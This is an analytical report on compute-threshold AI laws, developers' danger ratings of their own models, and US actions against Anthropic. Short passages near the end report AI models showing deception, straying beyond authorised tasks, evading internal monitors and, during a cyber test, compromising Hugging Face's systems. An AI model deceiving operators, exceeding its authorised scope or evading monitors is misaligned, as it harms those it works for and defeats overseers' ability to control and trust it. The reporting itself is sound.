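Since 2023, governments have written rules for AI models as well as for the chips that run them. Most of the rules for models use the amount of computation in training as an indirect measure of capability. This is counted in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers, and the usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A model that passes a threshold can normally still be sold to anyone, because these laws impose duties on its developer but don't restrict who can buy it. Any extra demand for such a model would therefore come from the label or the model's abilities, and rarely from restricted access.

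### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total computation is

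C ≈ 6 × P × D.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) recommends this formula to developers of large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers count only those.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

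That is almost four times the lower threshold and 38% of the higher one. The same model would have crossed 10²⁵ after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after 41 trillion.

Developers can also estimate training computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days at half their peak speed and 10²⁶ in 234 days. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The Commission also counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have, whereas the MTOPS formula for computers gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can reach the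 threshold in about half the time.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission wants developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they discard. They may leave out testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one. A company could in principle train a very large parent model, keep it in-house and sell a distilled model that stays under the threshold. The Commission can close part of this gap by treating an in-house model as on the market if it is essential to a product that others use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators still have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

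### The European "systemic risk" category

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and so to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the model is open-source, the developer loses its exemptions from some of the Act's paperwork. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

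A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most capable or otherwise poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact. In practice, the computation threshold probably matters more than this flexibility suggests. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation.

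The European Commission's online text of the provision, *Article 52*, includes a duty to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Such a list would come closer than anything else in these laws to an official list of the world's most powerful models. The provision sets no deadline, and no list seems to have appeared by December 2026. When one does, the obscure models on it will be the ones to watch, because their developers could show investors the entry as proof that they rank with the leading developers.

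The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

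### The American order that no released model crossed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a more alarming name, "dual-use foundation model". It meant a large, broadly trained model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until officials wrote a technical definition, developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days at full speed.

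President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that February, as the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If that is right, no general-purpose model above the threshold was released to the public while the order was in force. Developers reported privately, so customers would not have seen the classification anyway. The phrase may have influenced how officials and journalists thought about AI, but it cannot have helped to sell a particular model.

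The Biden administration also tried to use the same threshold for export control. Under a framework issued in January 2025, companies would have needed a licence to send the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above 10²⁶ FLOP to most countries. The framework exempted models that anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable one. It contained the only model threshold discussed here that would have prevented anyone from obtaining a model. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

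### State laws and South Korea

American states have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, but they apply the strictest requirements only to large companies. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
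| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models, also with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Large frontier developers" | Similar duties, and audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |
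| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet tests of technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks; report the results to the government | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

In California, smaller developers above the training-compute threshold still have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents. The revenue test spares a start-up most of the expense, but it also makes the label "large frontier developer" less clear to investors, because the label reflects a company's revenue, which is already in its accounts, as well as the size of the model it has trained.

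California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold. The new law required less of developers, which made a crude measure easier to accept.

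South Korea's extra tests make its category narrower than the computation threshold alone would. When the act took effect, officials reportedly said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all of them. A Korean company could therefore hardly use the category to promote its models, though the first company to qualify might get some attention.

### The argument over computation as a first filter

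Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for basing legal thresholds on training computation. More computation generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring more risk. None of these three links is reliable, so Heim and Koessler call computation a very crude proxy for risk.

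Heim and Koessler defend computation thresholds because a regulator needs some way to decide which models to examine. Developers can estimate the computation before training begins, early enough to secure their systems before there is a model to steal. Tests of ability come later, cost more and soon go out of date. Cloud companies can help to verify computation without seeing how a model works. Computation also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶, so most universities and small firms would fall below a high threshold. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

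Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker noted that small recent models often beat much larger older ones because developers had found better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer, which doesn't add to its training computation. Hooker concluded that the relationship between computation and risk was changing too fast for a fixed threshold, and that governments had given little justification for the thresholds they chose. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly use computation to decide who must report and run tests.

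DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a good test of both positions. It used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3's training computation was a third of the European threshold. Yet V3 did about as well on many tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took more than eleven times as much computation to train, according to a low-precision estimate by Epoch AI. This supports Hooker's prediction that computation thresholds would miss important models. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its abilities, but it would then be relying on an evaluation to identify a model that the computation threshold had missed.

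Heim and Koessler's advice on how to measure training computation has held up less well than their case for using it as a filter. They wanted regulators to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning of large models usually added about 1% more computation, and at most about 14%. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In 2025 xAI indicated that it had used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main run. The EU and California count the later training too, which now looks like the better choice.

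### How many models will cross

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers have been increasing training computation about fourfold annually. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have exceeded such thresholds by the end of 2028.

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available models, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
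| Median forecast, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% range | 103–306 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave 10 and 80 for the start of 2027. Both forecasts extend past trends and rely on a database that leaves out many lesser-known models. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals include models that developers may never offer in the EU or the United States.

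The label becomes less valuable to a buyer as more models cross the threshold. In early 2025, only a couple of models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If 80 or more have crossed that threshold by the end of 2028, many will be old or mediocre. Crossing a threshold is also becoming cheap. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost well under $2 million by the end of 2028.

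A relative threshold would avoid this. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The label would stay informative, so it would make a better advertisement than one based on a fixed threshold. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether their models qualified, since that would depend on how much compute their rivals had used.

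The Commission can raise the AI Act's compute threshold, and its web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. From 2027, California's technology department must advise each year on whether the state's definitions need updating.

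### Where the comparison with old computer limits fails

In January 2024, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, compared the 10²⁶ threshold with the export limit that had covered Apple's Power Mac G4. It suggested that people might one day laugh at the AI threshold too. Officials set both limits for the most powerful systems of their day, and systems that powerful were bound to become ordinary. The AI thresholds should become outdated faster, since training computation doubles about every six months and the computer limit rose at only about half that pace. Like clusters of ordinary PCs in the 1990s, distillation also poses a problem because it offers another way to get much of the same capability.

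An outdated export limit could lose a computer maker a foreign customer, while an outdated AI threshold mostly means more paperwork for a developer. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can sell it in every EU country once it has met its legal duties, and foreign rivals that sell such models there have the same duties. The threshold therefore gives rivals little reason to build a substitute, whereas India built its own supercomputer when it could not freely buy a Cray.

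The two numbers also measure different things. MTOPS rated what a computer could theoretically do for its owner, while training computation counts the operations used to make a model, which its users never see. Somebody choosing between two models can try both in an afternoon, and would learn more from that than from comparing their training computation.

### Who boasts of crossing

Most developers keep their models' training computation secret, which suggests that they expect little benefit from advertising that a model is above the threshold. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from mid-2025, gives precise estimates for only nine. For the rest, Epoch AI relied on clues such as test scores or the developer's resources, and it could not tell whether another 22 models were above the threshold. Companies also hide such details from competitors, so secrecy does not prove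 that the label is worthless.

Some developers have boasted about the scale of their training, but they compared it with that of other models rather than with legal thresholds. In November 2023, about two weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the American start-up Inflection announced that training Inflection-2 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, and said this put it in the same class as a leading Google model. Meta compared Llama 3.1's training computation with that of Llama 2. Huawei presented Pangu Ultra, which Epoch AI puts just above 10²⁵ FLOP, as proof that its own Ascend chips could train a large model. Scale evidently carries prestige in the industry, and did so before any government attached legal duties to it.

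DeepSeek, however, became famous in January 2025 largely because people thought it had achieved a lot with little computation.

Governments do treat weakness in AI as a national failing, but they tend not to measure it by the number of models above a legal computation threshold. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, complained that the EU had produced three large foundation models the year before, against 40 in the United States and 15 in China. That count did not depend on the EU's legal threshold, which the French company Mistral had already crossed twice by Epoch AI's estimates.

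There is therefore little direct evidence that the legal label confers prestige. Only a thorough search of launch announcements, investor documents and budget speeches could establish that nobody has used the label as Apple used the export limit. The EU's duties had also been enforceable for only four months by December 2026.

Resistance to the rules is easier to find. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for meeting the new duties, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It objected to the code, not to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It is less clear whether anyone has kept a model small to escape the rules. Meta's own figures put its video generator Movie Gen slightly under the threshold, but only three months earlier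 the company had released Llama 3.1, which was far above it. If models began to cluster just below a threshold only after the law was introduced, that would be much better evidence of avoidance.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

In an executive order on 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changed the term but not the legal definition. In federal documents, the new term therefore covers an email spam filter as well as the most capable model in the world. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything.

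If all products carry the same label, it cannot help anyone choose between them. The label gives no company an advantage over its rivals, and no company has to improve its product to get it.

The name might still make the field sound more important to a legislator voting on a budget or a foreign government wondering whether it is falling behind. It also sounds more like praise than a warning. Any effect on perceived importance would be very hard to measure, because the name was applied to every AI product at once, leaving no unlabelled products for comparison.

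## AI developers that declare their own models dangerous

Developers were calling their own AI models dangerous years before any law did. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 because people might misuse it, and by 2026 the leading American companies were rating their models against danger levels they had defined themselves. Unlike a regulator, a company gains from the attention such a warning brings. Outsiders therefore have little reason to believe the warning unless it also harms the company or independent testing confirms it.

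### When a company's warning is credible

Under the accurate rule in the earlier Bayes example, a regulator's label raised a product's chance of being top class from 20% to 69%. Suppose a publicity-minded developer would attach the same label to 90% of top-class models and 70% of ordinary ones. The chance then rises only to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56) ≈ 24%.

If an outside tester as accurate as that regulator then confirms the claim, the chance becomes

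(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 74%.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the tester.

Cost can do similar work. Let A be what the attention is worth to the developer, S the sales it gives up by withholding the model, and L the lawsuits, blame and regret it expects to avoid if the model really is dangerous. A developer with a harmless model gains from withholding it only if A is greater than S. One with a dangerous model gains if A + L is greater than S. Withholding therefore tells the two apart only when

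A < S < A + L.

If a company has little to sell, S is close to zero and the warning is almost free.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and beat earlier systems on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Nobody had measured that danger, and the fear of misuse came from reading samples of the model's writing.

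OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had confirmed that the text was convincing, but they had not shown that withholding the model prevented any harm.

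The delay cost OpenAI little, since it did not sell access to its language models until 2020. But it provoked at least one imitation. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. They probably would not have rebuilt the model if they could have downloaded it, so this looks like a small denial effect.

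Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI's warning about fake news. In a June email, later released in the American antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that the company was years behind Google in training large models. His concern was about capability, and Microsoft's engineers could recognize that gap without OpenAI's warning.

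### Company risk levels in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each later wrote rules for itself that defined levels of dangerous capability and promised certain protections once a model reached them. OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Writing rules in advance makes it harder for a company to call a model dangerous only when that helps its marketing, but the company still sets the levels, runs most of the tests and can change both.

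In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its first use of that level. The level is for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In one trial, volunteers planning a simulated task of this kind scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model passed the threshold, but had not established that it did. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biology on the same precautionary basis.

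Both companies made their models available to paying customers. They added filters that blocked certain biological questions, and Anthropic also made its model harder to steal. American and British government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, but each company rated its own model.

A precautionary label is weak advertising because, like an over-cautious regulator's label, it will cover many models that are not dangerous. OpenAI's first "High" rating for cybersecurity was also precautionary. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the rating in February 2026, the company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. By August, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's flagship model and a few earlier ones had a "High" rating.

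### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went much further on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Human reviewers had missed a few of these for decades. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

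The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, soon provided outside evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

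These results confirmed an advance, but a narrower one than the headlines implied. The network had no active defenders, and the evaluation did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and that it was not yet known whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Anthropic's sacrifice is harder to judge than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests. It committed up to $100 million in free usage. Later usage was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If Anthropic had too few chips to offer the model widely, it lost few sales by restricting it, and S in the inequality was small. The free usage was a real expense, but it also introduced the product to some of the world's largest software buyers.

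### Who asked for access

Banks and governments wanted the model almost at once.

- The US Treasury held a meeting with heads of large banks on 7 April, the day of the announcement, to make sure that they knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models, as RTÉ reported. The Treasury's own technology staff reportedly sought access too, to look for flaws in its systems.
- Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted Anthropic's regional head on 16 April about contact from British chief executives.
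- A day later, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named three Indian payment companies that had asked to test their systems with it.
- By 21 April Anthropic planned to admit European banks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, urged equal access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).
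- On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Japanese government and several Japanese banks were among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

This is the clearest surge of demand after a danger warning in any of the cases so far, and prestige explains little of it. The Indian companies wanted to find their own weaknesses before somebody else did. When a hacking tool is called dangerous, people need the same tool to protect themselves. The export limits of the 1990s created no such need, since people did not buy Power Macs for protection.

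Restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos added to the demand for it. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) quotes Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, as saying that "of course everyone is trying to gain access", though he also thought it right to limit access for the moment. Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorganChase had received an unfair advantage. This denial effect would have arisen with any useful tool that a competitor had first.

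The warning itself probably still mattered, because most of these buyers couldn't test the model. They had to rely on Anthropic, the Treasury and, from 15 April, an open letter in which the British government called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed. Official and commercial warnings arrived within days of each other, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects. Not all the interest took the form of orders. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* describes European officials who mainly wanted the United States to share what it knew.

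Investment is even harder to attribute. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 144% in the second quarter of the year, which began with the Mythos announcement. Few customers could buy Mythos Preview in those months, so other models must account for nearly all of that growth. The publicity may have helped sell them, but businesses were adopting AI agents quickly anyway. Comparing sales to companies that had asked for Mythos with sales to similar companies that hadn't would be more informative.

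### OpenAI's competing cyber models

On 14 April, a week after Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests from security professionals. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the release in effect a direct response to Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) described a race.

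Most of OpenAI's preparation must have come before Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which set up the programme for vetted users, is dated 5 February, two months earlier. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a restricted cyber product. Axios at first took this to be a new model held back as Mythos was, then corrected the story, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies*. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was preparing for more capable models of its own in the coming months.

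Anthropic's announcement may still have affected the date and scale of OpenAI's rollout. On 14 April OpenAI said it would open the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was plainly competing with Anthropic, whose exclusive launch had come a week earlier. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 US government cyber specialists a week after its own announcement. Mythos may therefore have sped up the race to sell cyber models by days or weeks, but there is no sign that it started their development.

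Both companies were also developing the underlying capability at about the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That is not statistically different from three of ten, since a model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed in three or more of ten runs nearly half the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the institute concluded the gains were not confined to one family of models.

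After OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it rivalled Mythos but had drawn far less fanfare and political resistance. The article asked what had really triggered the Trump administration's concern about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led to an export order. Capability alone evidently does not determine how much attention a model gets. But Mythos came first, and a second model of the same strength is less newsworthy, so Anthropic's warning cannot explain all of the difference.

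### The "Critical" rating for Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

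OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cyber test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the public did not wait long. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and withheld only its advanced cyber abilities, which went first to a small group of testers. The company warned ordinary customers that the new checks might sometimes slow or stop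 legitimate work. The rating therefore made the product somewhat less convenient for buyers, which is better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than a press release.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports a 39% success rate on its hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results suggest a sharp improvement, but it is less clear whether that improvement extends to the best-protected targets.

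OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, and AISI published a more striking result on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that, unlike the weakly defended earlier one, had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | AISI test network | Successful runs | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
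| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 | April |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | By early May |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None | December |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December |

The May figures for Mythos come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that AISI said the results supported the "Critical" rating for both models. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), which is still far above anything AISI had seen in the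 spring.

The test fits the second condition for the rating particularly well, because the models received an objective and no further instructions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, some Windows protections were also off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result therefore confirms what the models can do, but it is little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. It also came three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so it cannot explain the earlier purchases.

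### The charge that danger claims are marketing

Since GPT-2, critics have accused developers of advertising through fear. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, said in 2019 that OpenAI was hyping its model and spreading fear while making it harder for others to check the work. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter.

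Anthropic's critics have interests too, though that doesn't make them wrong. Altman's comparison describes the banks' predicament rather well, but he runs a competitor. Within five months, his company had declared a model "Critical" and limited access to its most dangerous abilities. Sacks was defending an administration that disagreed with Anthropic about regulation, and Nvidia sells chips to model developers.

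Some security experts told Axios in April that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. If so, a count of thousands exaggerates the danger, whatever the developer's motives. But Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the software's maintainers had accepted and repaired. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners are outsiders, but Anthropic chose them and reported the total, so AISI's tests are stronger evidence.

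People without a model to sell also took Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos seriously. On the day Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to the model, the software developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The head of Barclays, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called Mythos a serious threat to the world's banks.

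The argument often conflates two claims, that the danger is exaggerated and that the company profits from describing it. Outside tests can address only the first. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI set out to measure a change in capability and did not judge Anthropic's motives. AISI has largely answered the claim of exaggeration for Mythos and Astra, but a true warning can still be excellent advertising. Anthropic also loosened its restriction as better safeguards and newer models arrived. By October 2026, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, which made the models look more like a product with unusually strict customer checks than a guarded weapon.

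### Disclosures that make poor advertisements

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and Moonshot published the lower figure. If danger made models sell better, we would instead expect developers to leave dangerous abilities in and publicise the highest score.

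That is good evidence that at least one company valued a reputation for restraint above nine points on a test. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%. Customers still saw a large improvement, and they could tell from the higher figure what the company could have built. Moonshot also published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out.

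OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had no comparable replacement on sale until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

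This disclosure could not make GPT-6.1 Astra more attractive, even if it improved OpenAI's reputation for caution. A bank might want a model that is frighteningly good at finding flaws, but it has no use for one that deceives its operators. OpenAI had made a similar admission about GPT-6 Astra, which it did sell. On the day of that model's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. The charge that developers' warnings are marketing explains warnings about a model's power much better than it explains admissions like these.

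## US government action against named AI developers and models in 2026

The US government acted twice in 2026 against Anthropic, whose warning about Claude Mythos Preview attracted many banks and governments. In February the Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk" because it did not trust Anthropic's leaders. In June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apparently because they could attack computer systems. Only the June order concerned what a model could do. If a danger label attracts customers by indicating that a model performs well, that order should have helped Anthropic more, but Claude's popularity rose more visibly after the February designation.

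### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of the model. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

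The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the talks failed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

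At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic only from contracts involving national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons.

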